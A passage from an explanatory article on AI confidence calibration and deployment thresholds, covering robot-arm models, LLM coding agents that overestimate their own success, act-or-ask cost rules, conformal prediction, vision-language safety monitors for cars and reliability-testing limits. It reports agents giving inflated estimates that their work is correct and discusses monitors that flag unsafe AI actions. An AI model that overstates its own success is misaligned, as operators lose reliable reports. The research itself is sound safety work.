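| Temperature scaling | 0.218 |
| Best existing method tested | 0.184 |
| Averaging over altered images | 0.162 |
| Averaging and both anomaly scores | 0.116 |

The full method's error was 37 per cent lower than that of the best existing method, the same distance-based one that gave mixed results in the image study. The full method also had an ECE of 0.121 in normal driving, so its confidence was still about 12 percentage points off in both settings.

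The ECE was 0.116 with or without the motion score, so the score did not improve calibration. A car with faulty steering soon leaves its usual path, and the camera images start to look unfamiliar. A fault at the water plant might not produce unfamiliar data. A chlorine sensor stuck at a normal value sends the model ordinary numbers, which an autoencoder would easily reconstruct. Mao and colleagues suggest that the motion score could still matter for faults that don't affect the camera images. The plant's equivalent of the motion score would be a second chlorine sensor.

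### A robot's confidence during a task

The chlorine model can score each dose separately, but a robot needs many movements to complete one task, and its confidence may be reliable at some points in the task and not at others. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested four models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. The models represent movements as tokens, much as a language model represents words. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and tested how well that average predicted whether the whole task would succeed.

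The tests used four sets of ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate, with 50 starting arrangements for each task. Before making their first movement, two of the models tended to be better calibrated on the sets where they succeeded more often. The pattern was less clear for the other two, which represent movements in a more compressed form.

The researchers tested a full and a compressed version of one of the models, OpenVLA, on three sets of tasks each, and tracked both versions throughout each task. In all six cases, the calibration error fell sharply until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or rose back towards its starting value. The gap in confidence between successful and failed attempts also tended to be widest around the halfway point.

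Confidence improves as the arm approaches an object, presumably because the camera gets a better view. The later decline probably happens because the token probabilities describe the next movement and not the whole task. After knocking over a wine bottle, for example, a robot can assign a high probability to its next gripper movement even though it can no longer complete the task.

Zollo and Zemel sketched a monitor that would stop the robot when it was close to an object and its confidence was in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, the monitor could have stopped the robot before it touched the bottle and knocked it over. In another, confidence fell below the limit while the robot was grasping the bottle, but the robot then succeeded. These individual examples don't show how often the monitor would be right. The researchers also worked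 out each stage from the total length of the attempt, which a live monitor wouldn't have.

The evidence was more systematic for two corrections. The first reworded the instruction 20 times and averaged the resulting confidence scores, which reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by up to about 40 per cent. The second shifted and stretched the scores (Platt scaling), with a separate adjustment for each direction of movement and for the gripper. Separate adjustments worked better than a single one, by almost 20 per cent in some cases, because some kinds of movement had twice the calibration error of others.

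These results all come from simulation, on tasks similar to those in the models' training. They don't cover worn joints, delayed signals or unfamiliar objects, and the evidence on dataset shift suggests calibration would be worse in those conditions. Zollo and Zemel point out that an equivalent study on real robots would need thousands of attempts.

### Overconfidence in software agents

Users can also ask an LLM agent whether it has completed a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 100 software tasks that required changes to about four files on average. A fresh copy of the same model then reviewed the finished code and estimated the probability that it was correct. The reviewer could read the files but not run the tests.

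In a second version, the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows both versions.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, told to find bugs | ECE, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

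All three models greatly overestimated their success rates. Their estimates were also little better than chance at separating good code from bad. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates were mostly close to 100 per cent whether or not the code worked.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced expected calibration error (ECE) for every model, but raised the cost per task from 23 cents to 52. In one task, a program had to return an extra identifier, and the proposed change failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85 per cent chance of being correct. The reviewer told to find bugs noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25 per cent.

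However, a lower ECE doesn't always mean that the reviewer has found more faults. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates nearly as much on the tasks it had solved (11 percentage points) as on those it had failed (12). Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the original estimates much further, to 0.01, but it doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58.

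For the other two models, the request lowered estimates more on failed tasks than on solved ones, so the reviewers may have found some real faults. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

Estimates made before or during the work were not much better. The models' estimates before starting had slightly higher AUROCs (0.53 to 0.64) than their estimates after seeing the finished code, although this difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. During the work, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent three quarters of the way through. The drop was slightly larger on tasks where the model succeeded than on tasks where it failed.

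Asking several models didn't solve the problem either. Before the work began, all three models agreed on whether the task would succeed or fail in 87 per cent of cases, but only 13 per cent of those predictions were right. When the models reviewed the work for bugs, they agreed on 44 per cent of tasks and were right on 38 per cent of those.

These were coding tasks, and stronger models have since replaced all three. Greater ability could remove the average overconfidence without making the estimates more useful. For example, a model that gives every task about a 75 per cent chance of success becomes well calibrated once it solves 75 per cent of them, but its estimates still don't help identify which tasks it will fail. A test of a newer agent should therefore report AUROC as well as the gap between estimated and actual success.

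### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated task

An engineer might try to estimate a task's chance of success by multiplying the confidence scores for its steps, rather than assessing the whole task directly. Suppose an LLM agent at the water plant brings a standby filter into service in ten steps, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 95 per cent, and one failed step ruins the task. Multiplying gives 0.95¹⁰, or about a 60 per cent chance of success.

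Multiplying the confidence scores for each step gives the right confidence for the whole task only if the steps fail independently. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task whose outcome depends on one toss of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50 per cent per step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying gives 25 per cent for the task. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

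For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. In the coin example, ρ is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. For the ten-step filter task, the true chance of success could be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no two steps ever fail together, to 95 per cent, if all ten always fail together. The step scores would be perfectly calibrated throughout that range. If the agent can retry a failed step, then even the assumption behind the multiplication is wrong.

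Lin and colleagues then measured the confidence of real agents during their tasks. In two runs, the agents answered questions by searching for information, with a limit of six steps. In the other two, which were closer to physical work, they had up to 50 steps to do household jobs in a text-based simulation. At each step, the agent gave separate confidence scores for the current action and for the success of the whole task. The table shows how far the whole-task score was above or below the actual success rate.

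| Model | Task | Early steps (percentage points) | Late steps (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Questions | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Questions | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Household | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Household | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents were more overconfident late in the task, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 estimates. Successful attempts usually finish early, so most attempts still running near the step limit fail, and the agents didn't lower their estimates to match.

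An average over all steps hides this late overconfidence. A standard correction reduced Qwen2.5-32B's overall calibration error on the questions from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence in late steps almost unchanged.

The software agents seemed to behave differently, because their overconfidence shrank as they worked. This may be partly due to how the researchers chose their checkpoints. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates at fixed fractions of every attempt, so successes and failures counted equally at each stage. Lin and colleagues grouped estimates by step number, so their late groups contained only attempts that hadn't yet finished. A live monitor would also have to work by step number, because it can count the steps an agent has taken but not the steps that remain.

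In the household jobs, counting steps predicted failure better than asking the agent how confident it was. The step count had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B, while the agents' own estimates scored 0.53 and 0.29. Llama's score below 0.5 means that it tended to be more confident in attempts that failed. Correcting its estimates brought the calibration error below 0.001, but only by making them nearly the same every time. For Gemini on the questions, however, the agent's estimates ranked attempts better than the step count did, so an engineer would have to test both on the job in question. If bringing the filter into service normally takes ten minutes and the agent has spent forty, the elapsed time may well be a better warning than the agent's estimate.

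The household simulation also allowed each step to be checked, and a step counted as a mistake if it left the agent further from its goal. On average, Qwen made its first mistake a third of the way through an attempt and Llama a fifth of the way through. Both models gave that action a confidence of about 85 per cent. In roughly 60 per cent of the attempts that contained a mistake, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake. Yet no more than 10 per cent of those attempts succeeded, apparently because undoing the damage used up the remaining steps. A town with twelve hours of water in its tank would also have limited time to recover from a mistake.

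Overall, the agents were underconfident about their individual steps but, late in the task, overconfident about the whole job. Good calibration on one is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on the other. Mistakes also tended to occur in the same attempts, so multiplying the success rates for each step underestimated how often an attempt was faultless. After 20 steps, this method gave Qwen a 49 per cent chance of having made no mistakes, but 62 per cent of its attempts had none.

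A single confidence score can also combine different kinds of doubt. If an operator tells the filter agent to "put the tank back to normal", the agent may be sure how to work the valves but unsure whether the operator means the water level or the chlorine. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) had agents report their confidence in an action separately from their doubt about the request. Half of the test tasks left out necessary details. On simulated household jobs, averaged over five models, separate scores raised F1 by 73 per cent over a single confidence score. F1 combines the share of unclear requests that an agent asked about with the share of its questions that were necessary.

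### Training an agent to predict its own failure

The agents in these tests had no special training in judging their chances, so better training might fix the problem. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on simulated household jobs. During training, the agent attempted each task six times and gave a confidence c at every step. Once the attempt had ended, each step earned a reward of

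1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the whole attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, so an agent earns the most on average by reporting its true chance of success.

Hathidara tested four versions of the reward. Across all steps, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Much of the drop in ECE came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded, as its average confidence fell from 48 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent. Only about 6 per cent of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts lasted longer, so a constant forecast of 6 per cent would have had an ECE near zero.

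The agent learned something beyond the average. Over the first three steps of each attempt, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of all these early steps, 20 per cent belonged to successful attempts. Among the tenth with the highest confidence, that share rose from 49 per cent to between 56 and 66 per cent. A control version that rewarded the agent only for reporting its confidence in the right format produced no such gain.

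An agent can raise its AUROC by recognising hard tasks or by noticing when a particular attempt is going wrong. Hathidara separated the two by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. On the household tasks, the agent showed no measurable improvement in telling these attempts apart. Its AUROC rose because it got better at ranking the tasks by difficulty, and part of this gain was present at the first step, before the agent had seen any result of its actions.

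In a second set of simulated text games, training helped the agent distinguish between attempts at the same task. AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the benefit disappeared when measured over the whole attempt. A third live test, on simulated shopping, was inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model showed a small improvement on the household jobs.

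An agent trained this way could be useful at the water plant if it passed difficult jobs to the operator before touching anything. There is less reason to rely on it to notice halfway through a job that it has opened the wrong valve. Lin and colleagues also found that untrained agents were most overconfident in the late stages of a task.

A water company could not train an agent this way on a working plant. Each version of Hathidara's household agent made nearly 3,000 attempts in training, and many of them failed. The company would have to use a simulator, so the agent would learn how often it fails there. If the simulated valves never stick and the simulated sensors never drift, the agent's confidence will be too high on a plant where real ones do.

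## How confident must a system be before acting beats asking?

Suppose engineers solved all these problems, so that an output with confidence p was right with probability p. The water company would still have to decide how high p must be before the model changes a dose without asking the operator. The threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how much time and effort asking would take, and how often the operator is wrong.

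### The act-or-ask threshold

Let L be the loss from a wrong action. If the model acts alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the company pays a cost D for the operator's time and the delay. The operator also errs with some probability h, and if that mistake causes the same loss L, asking costs hL + D on average. Acting alone is better when

(1 − p)L < hL + D,

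which is the same as

p > 1 − h − D/L.

Now suppose the plant's storage tank is empty for cleaning, so water goes straight from the plant to the town. A wrong dose would cost $5 million in illness and compensation, and each question to the operator costs $200. If the operator is never wrong, the model should act alone only when its confidence is above 99.996 per cent. If the operator is wrong once in a thousand decisions, the threshold falls to 99.896 per cent. The table shows the expected cost of one decision.

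| Model's confidence | Acting alone | Asking a perfect operator | Asking an operator who errs once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $50,000 | $200 | $5,200 |
| 99.9% | $5,000 | $200 | $5,200 |
| 99.99% | $500 | $200 | $5,200 |
| 99.999% | $50 | $200 | $5,200 |

Even at 99 per cent confidence, acting here costs almost ten times as much as asking the fallible operator. However, a company that assumes its operator is perfect will set the threshold too high. A model with 99.95 per cent confidence errs once in 2,000 decisions. Referring those decisions to an operator who errs once in 1,000 doubles the number of mistakes and costs the company $200 per referral.

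### The reject option

Researchers call a model's option to withhold an answer the reject option. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, credit the cost-based version to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. But Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, had already worked out how a machine that reads printed characters could minimise its expected loss, or its error rate for a given rejection rate.

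Under Chow's rule, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c, and the machine answers only if its probability of being right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, so a probability above 0.8 is enough. For the water plant with a perfect operator, c is $200 divided by $5 million, or 0.00004.

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, however well the next decision-maker handles the case. Later work on "learning to defer" also accounts for that decision-maker's mistakes. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that one model should pass a case to another when the expected drop in the error rate is larger than the penalty for passing it on. If an operator takes the place of the second model, the system should ask when (1 − h) − p > D/L, which gives the same threshold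 as before.

Engineers can also train a model to complement the operator. The method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) can give less weight to training examples the operator gets right, so the ones the operator gets wrong have more influence on the model.

The operator's error rate varies, and in an emergency both h and D are likely to rise. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows that the best rule uses the expert's chance of being right on that case at that moment. If the operator gets one dose in 50 wrong at four in the morning, the threshold drops to about 98 per cent. Because the rule only compares acting with asking, the threshold drops when asking becomes a worse option, even though the model is no safer.

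Comparing acting with asking doesn't establish that either option is acceptable. When the tank is empty, asking an operator who errs once in a thousand times about all 288 doses has an expected cost of about $1.5 million a day, and so does letting a model act exactly at the threshold. Buying the day's water from a neighbouring town would be cheaper at almost any price.

The company would only have an estimate of p, and thresholds this high leave little room for error. If a model's confidence is 99.996 per cent but it is right 99.9 per cent of the time, acting alone costs an average of $5,000 per decision instead of $200. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, warn against using Chow's rule when confidence scores are estimates. They prefer to set the threshold using the model's measured rates of right and wrong answers.

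A system may reject a case because the readings are ambiguous, as when they fit several different doses, or because they are unlike anything in the training data, as when a sensor has broken. Confidence scores often reveal ambiguity but can miss unfamiliar readings.

### Three wrong doses a day

A perfectly calibrated model that set 288 doses a day, each with 99 per cent confidence, would get about three wrong a day (288 × 0.01 = 2.88), or roughly 1,050 a year. Whether these errors matter depends on whether something catches them and whether they cancel out or accumulate.

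With the tank back in service and holding twelve hours' supply, each five-minute dose treats 1/144 of the water in it. If the water mixes well, one dose with half the right amount of chlorine lowers the tank's average chlorine level by about 0.35 per cent. Three such doses lower it by about one per cent, or less if one is too high instead of too low. But if a fault halves every dose for three hours, a quarter of the tank is underdosed and the average falls by about 12 per cent. The analyser half an hour downstream could catch that fault after about six doses.

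Dilution doesn't help with errors that add up. If a model controlling the tank's level let out slightly too much water every cycle, each error would be trivial, but the tank would eventually run dry.

The loss L therefore differs greatly between situations. If one wrong dose in 10,000 led to the $5 million loss and the others did no harm, the average loss per wrong dose would be $500, and the threshold would fall to about 60 per cent. The same model, with the same scores, could reasonably set most doses alone on an ordinary day and refer nearly all of them while the tank is empty. But the $500 average applies only to scattered errors, not to a run of wrong doses from a stuck sensor.

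### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee without relying on the model's own confidence. It replaces a single prediction with a range or set of answers that has a chosen probability of containing the true one.

Say the chlorine model predicts what the downstream analyser will read. Engineers first choose how often they will accept a reading outside the predicted range, α, for example 10 per cent. They then take n past decisions that the model did not train on, say 99, and record how far each prediction was from the actual reading. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and pick the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is the 90th. If the 90th error is 0.08 milligrams per litre, they give every new prediction a range of 0.08 either side.

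The company could let the model act alone whenever a prediction's whole range lies inside the safe band, say 0.5 to 1.0 milligrams per litre. The model could then act on a prediction of 0.70, but a prediction of 0.55 would go to the operator because its range extends down to 0.47.

The method relies on the new decision being exchangeable with the old ones, which means that all 100 decisions were equally likely to come in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th old error. In general,

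P(the range contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds for any model and any pattern of errors, but a poor model produces ranges so wide that the system nearly always has to ask.

Strict guarantees need a lot of data. Matching the 99.996 per cent threshold means a miss rate of 0.00004, and at that rate the method gives an infinite range until the engineers have 24,999 past decisions, or almost three months' worth. Those decisions also wouldn't be exchangeable with the next season's, because the weather and the state of the sensors would differ.

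The cut-off can trigger a fallback controller instead of a question to a person. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when such a controller should take over from a robot that is likely to spill a bottle.

### Why the guarantee is only an average

A 90 per cent guarantee, like calibration, holds only on average across cases like those in the calibration data, so most of the misses could occur in cloudy water.

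In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) measured this effect with a simulated robot on ground that was slippery in places. They aimed for ranges that would contain the robot's next position and speed 90 per cent of the time. With a single cut-off for all conditions, the ranges contained them 100 per cent of the time on normal ground but only 62 to 72 per cent on slippery ground.

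They then grouped situations by camera view, speed and planned action, and calibrated each group separately. Coverage was above 90 per cent on both kinds of ground, even on maps that had contributed no calibration data. The robot reached all its goals without a collision in all 30 runs on each of four maps, while the robot with the single cut-off never did. The method still needed data from slippery ground elsewhere, and the planning tests assumed that the robot identified every visible obstacle correctly.

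*Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) argues for the same approach in cars with worn or failed steering, brakes or motors. The team ran 33,300 simulated manoeuvres to predict how far such a car would stray from its planned path, and wants the guarantee to hold within each regime as well as overall.

Engineers can't get a guarantee for every individual decision by dividing the data into ever smaller groups. Marques and Berenson cite a proof that, with finite data, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input unless the range it predicts includes every possible outcome.

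Averages are especially likely to hide rare dangerous cases. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language models, which take images and text as input, as safety monitors for a simulated car. Each model received a camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it and judged whether following that path for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision. The researchers then applied conformal prediction, aiming to flag 90 per cent of the unsafe paths.

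| Model | Unsafe paths flagged | Safe paths flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, uncalibrated | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos, uncalibrated | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

This result depended on using separate corrections for safe and unsafe paths. With a shared correction, the monitors flagged only 71 and 67 per cent of the unsafe paths, because safe paths were five times as common as unsafe ones in the test and the average mostly reflected them.

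The calibrated monitors also raised many false alarms. On the 15,321 test images, the Qwen monitor would have raised about 8,900 alarms, three quarters of them false. Collisions are much rarer in ordinary driving, so an even larger share of the alarms would be false. If each alarm meant asking a person, the cost D would soon add up, and the monitor would still miss one collision in ten.

### Losses that are hard to price

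Nobody can say with much confidence whether a wrong dose would cost $5 million or $50 million, and some people would refuse to put a price on illness at all. But the exact figure has little effect on the threshold. With an operator who errs once in a thousand, the threshold is 99.88 per cent if L is $1 million and 99.90 per cent if L is $50 million. As L grows, D/L shrinks towards zero, and the rule becomes that the model should act if it is less likely than the operator to be wrong. The company then needs a good estimate of h, the operator's error rate, which may be as hard to estimate as L.

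The rule also assumes that a mistake by the model costs the same as a mistake by the operator. If the model's mistakes cost $10 million each and the operator's cost $5 million, perhaps because operators notice their own mistakes sooner, the threshold rises to 99.948 per cent.

The company can also decide when the model should ask without weighing the harm of an error against the harm of asking. Franc, Prusa and Voracek point out that the two are hard to compare when they have different units, such as cases of illness and minutes of delay. They compare Chow's rule, which relies on that comparison, with two alternatives. In one, the company caps the error rate among the decisions the model makes alone, and the model makes as many as the cap allows. In the other, the company fixes the share of decisions the model must make alone and minimises the errors among them. Franc and colleagues prove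 that all three approaches lead to the same kind of policy, which is to rank decisions by risk, act below a cut-off and ask above it.

For example, the water company could cap errors at 12 per cent, counting near misses as errors. In the test of 1,000 chlorine decisions, the model was wrong in 106 (11.8 per cent) of the 900 cases where its confidence was 80 or 95 per cent, so it could make those 900 decisions alone and refer the other 100. With a cap of 10 per cent, it could act alone only on the 700 decisions where its confidence was 95 per cent.

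This method needs scores that rank decisions well, but they needn't be calibrated, because the company counts the errors directly. The company has to check enough decisions to establish the error rate, and a rate of one in a thousand takes far more trials to verify than one in ten. Somebody also has to choose the cap, which is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

### Rare catastrophes

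Expected cost is a reasonable guide to losses a company can absorb many times, but a poor one to losses it can suffer only once. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 billion both have an expected cost of $5,000. A water company might survive the first loss but probably not the second. It also cannot offset a death with the $200 it saved on each of thousands of correct doses.

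Safety standards instead limit how often dangerous failures can occur, regardless of the savings. If no other safeguard protected the town, safety integrity level (SIL) 1 would allow at most one dangerous failure in 1.2 million decisions. This limit is about 1,250 times stricter than the 99.896 per cent threshold, and an operator who errs once in a thousand decisions would also far exceed it. The company can still use the cost rule, but only to choose among options that meet the limit.

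In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) capped the failure rate in this way for a robot arm that works beside people. Their system uses cameras to predict where 13 of a person's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds. It then uses conformal prediction to place a sphere around each predicted position, large enough to contain the joint 99.99 per cent of the time. The robot moves only if it could stop before touching the person, wherever their joints are within those spheres.

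In simulation, with a person in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of every hour, the researchers put an upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 120 years of operation, which is within the SIL 2 range. When they sized the spheres by assuming that prediction errors followed a bell curve, the bound was 1.6 × 10⁻² per hour, or about one in 62 hours.

Thumm and colleagues call their result necessary but not sufficient for certification. The relevant standard also requires protection against common causes of failure and against software faults, and their system has no backup hardware.

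### Right outputs and safe actions

The company needs the probability that an action will cause harm, but the p in the threshold is the probability that an output is right. A right output can still lead to harm if, for example, the chlorine model chooses the right dose but the pump fails to deliver it, and most wrong doses hurt nobody.

Thumm and colleagues measured both how often their predictions missed and how often a miss would be dangerous. In 1.3 per cent of predictions, at least one joint was outside its sphere. This is much more than 0.01 per cent, partly because each prediction contains 130 spheres, any of which can miss. They then replayed the misses at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot. Only four of these placements led to a contact that the safety check failed to prevent. Here, the error rate of the predictions greatly overstated the danger, but it could understate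 the danger in a system where small errors have large effects.

Another approach is to predict safety directly. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) trained predictors that use recent camera images to estimate the chance that a system will still be safe some frames later. They tested the predictors on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole and a small physical car. They used conformal prediction to bound the gap between the predicted and actual chance of safety, averaged over groups of similar predictions. The bounds held in 96 to 98.5 per cent of cases, against a target of 95 per cent.

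However, the average bound was between 4 and 9 percentage points either side of the prediction. That may be precise enough to decide that a car should slow down, but not to determine whether the chance of safety is above or below 99.896 per cent.

The predictors were also less reliable on unfamiliar images. Some of them forecast future images and then classify them as safe or unsafe, but the forecasts can look quite different from the real images in the training data. For the racing car, the classifier accepted 0.4 per cent of unsafe scenes as safe on ordinary images and 53 per cent on distorted forecasts. Adjusting the classifier to each new image reduced that share to 7 per cent. On the physical car, the share rose from 2.7 to 18 per cent, and the adjustment reduced it to 9 per cent.

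## How much error-free operation would show that an AI controller is safe enough?

The water company could judge the model by its record instead of its confidence scores. Suppose the company runs a trial with the storage tank full, so that a single bad dose does little harm, and an independent analyser finds no badly wrong doses. A clean record over 100 doses is weaker evidence of safety than one over 100,000, and a short calculation shows how much weaker.

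### The rule of three

If each decision has the same probability p of being badly wrong, and the decisions are independent, the chance of getting n good ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, engineers reject any value of p that would have produced such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they can't reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

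For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 1,000 decisions without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about three in 1,000. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 if there is one failure and 6.3 if there are two.

When the tank was empty, the model needed to be right 99.996 per cent of the time to match a perfect operator, or 99.896 per cent to match one who errs once in a thousand decisions. The table shows how long an error-free record would have to be to support these accuracy claims and some stricter ones.

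| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free operation needed | Time for one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.104% of decisions | 2,900 decisions | 10 days |
| 0.004% of decisions | 75,000 decisions | 260 days |
| One in 100,000 hours (the SIL 1 limit) | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| One in a million hours | 3 million hours | 342 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

A model that gets one dose in 10,000 badly wrong meets the first threshold but not the second. It would have a 75 per cent chance of passing the ten-day trial and a less than 0.1 per cent chance of passing the 260-day trial.

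Running many units at once accumulates operating hours faster. For example, 342 identical plants could collect three million hours in a year. But Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that a million copies running for an hour each show little about whether any of them would run for two hours. A fault that takes five years to develop would not appear in any of the 342 plants that year.

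### Errors that come in runs

Consecutive doses depend on the same sensors and nearly the same water, so the model's bad doses would probably come in runs. Suppose its long-term error rate is one in 25,000, the stricter threshold, but each fault lasts three hours and spoils 36 doses in a row. A fault would then begin on average once in 900,000 decisions, or about every eight and a half years. This model would have a 92 per cent chance of completing the 260-day trial without an error, compared with the 5 per cent assumed in the rule of three.

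The company would need a trial 36 times as long to restore the original level of assurance. The 260 days would become almost 26 years, and the ten days would become about a year. Even without long faults, ten days would cover only one kind of weather, and a 260-day trial that began in June would end in February, before the spring thaw.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) notes that independence is easier to defend when a system has to act only rarely and returns to the same state in between. This fits the plant's outlet valve much better than its dosing model. If engineers tested the valve once a day under realistic conditions, 300 successful closures would support a claim that it fails less than once in 100 attempts.

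Assessors can also allow for some correlation between outcomes instead of assuming independence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that a flawless record then sometimes gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. This is presumably because a flawless record could be a single run of good luck, while scattered failures suggest that the outcomes are independent.

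### The limits of testing

Airliners have some of the strictest targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

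Testing can still take impractically long if developers fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as testers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once testers had removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

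Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, published a similar argument the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. One of their results is that a system with a clean record has roughly even odds of lasting as long again. If an assessor starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after a clean period t the chance of a further clean period s is

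t / (t + s),

which is one half when s equals t. If the water plant's model has run cleanly for 260 days and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about a 50 per cent chance of another clean 260 days. For a 90 per cent chance, the company could look only 29 days ahead. To be 90 per cent sure of a clean year, it would need a clean record of nine years.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that the problem remained and some targets had become harder to verify. The protection system of a planned British nuclear reactor was allowed one failure in a billion demands, compared with one in ten million for an earlier reactor. However, they rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit for all software, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. What engineers can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they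 can practically collect. If they can't show enough, the remaining choices are to use the system with limited confidence, accept a less strict target at first, or not use it.

In practice, regulators approve such systems on the basis of engineering analysis, which may be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example in which 90 per cent of newly certified airliner types have at most one accident in ten million flights, but the other 10 per cent have one in 100. Without other information, a passenger on a new type faces a risk of

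0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

or one in 1,000. Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the certificate is wrong.

Accident-free operation lowers the risk quickly in this example because the bad types crash often. A type that crashes once in 100 flights has only about one chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000 flights safely, so a type that completes them is almost certainly one of the good ones, and the risk drops to about 1.5 in ten million. A short record is a much weaker test when the bad types are only moderately dangerous. If they crash once in 10,000 flights, the risk starts at about one in 100,000, and 1,000 safe flights hardly change it, because 90 per cent of the bad types would also complete them.

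Strigini suggests that developers also make a weaker backup claim, for example, that the accident rate would be no worse than one in 10,000 even if the main analysis were wrong. This limits the risk early on, when the operating record is too short to help. At the water plant, the independent outlet valve could support such a claim.

### Using what engineers already know

The rule of three leaves out what engineers knew before the trial. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, because it starts with a probability for each possible failure rate (the prior) and updates those probabilities as results arrive. But few engineers can justify a complete prior, and when the trial has no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior they choose.

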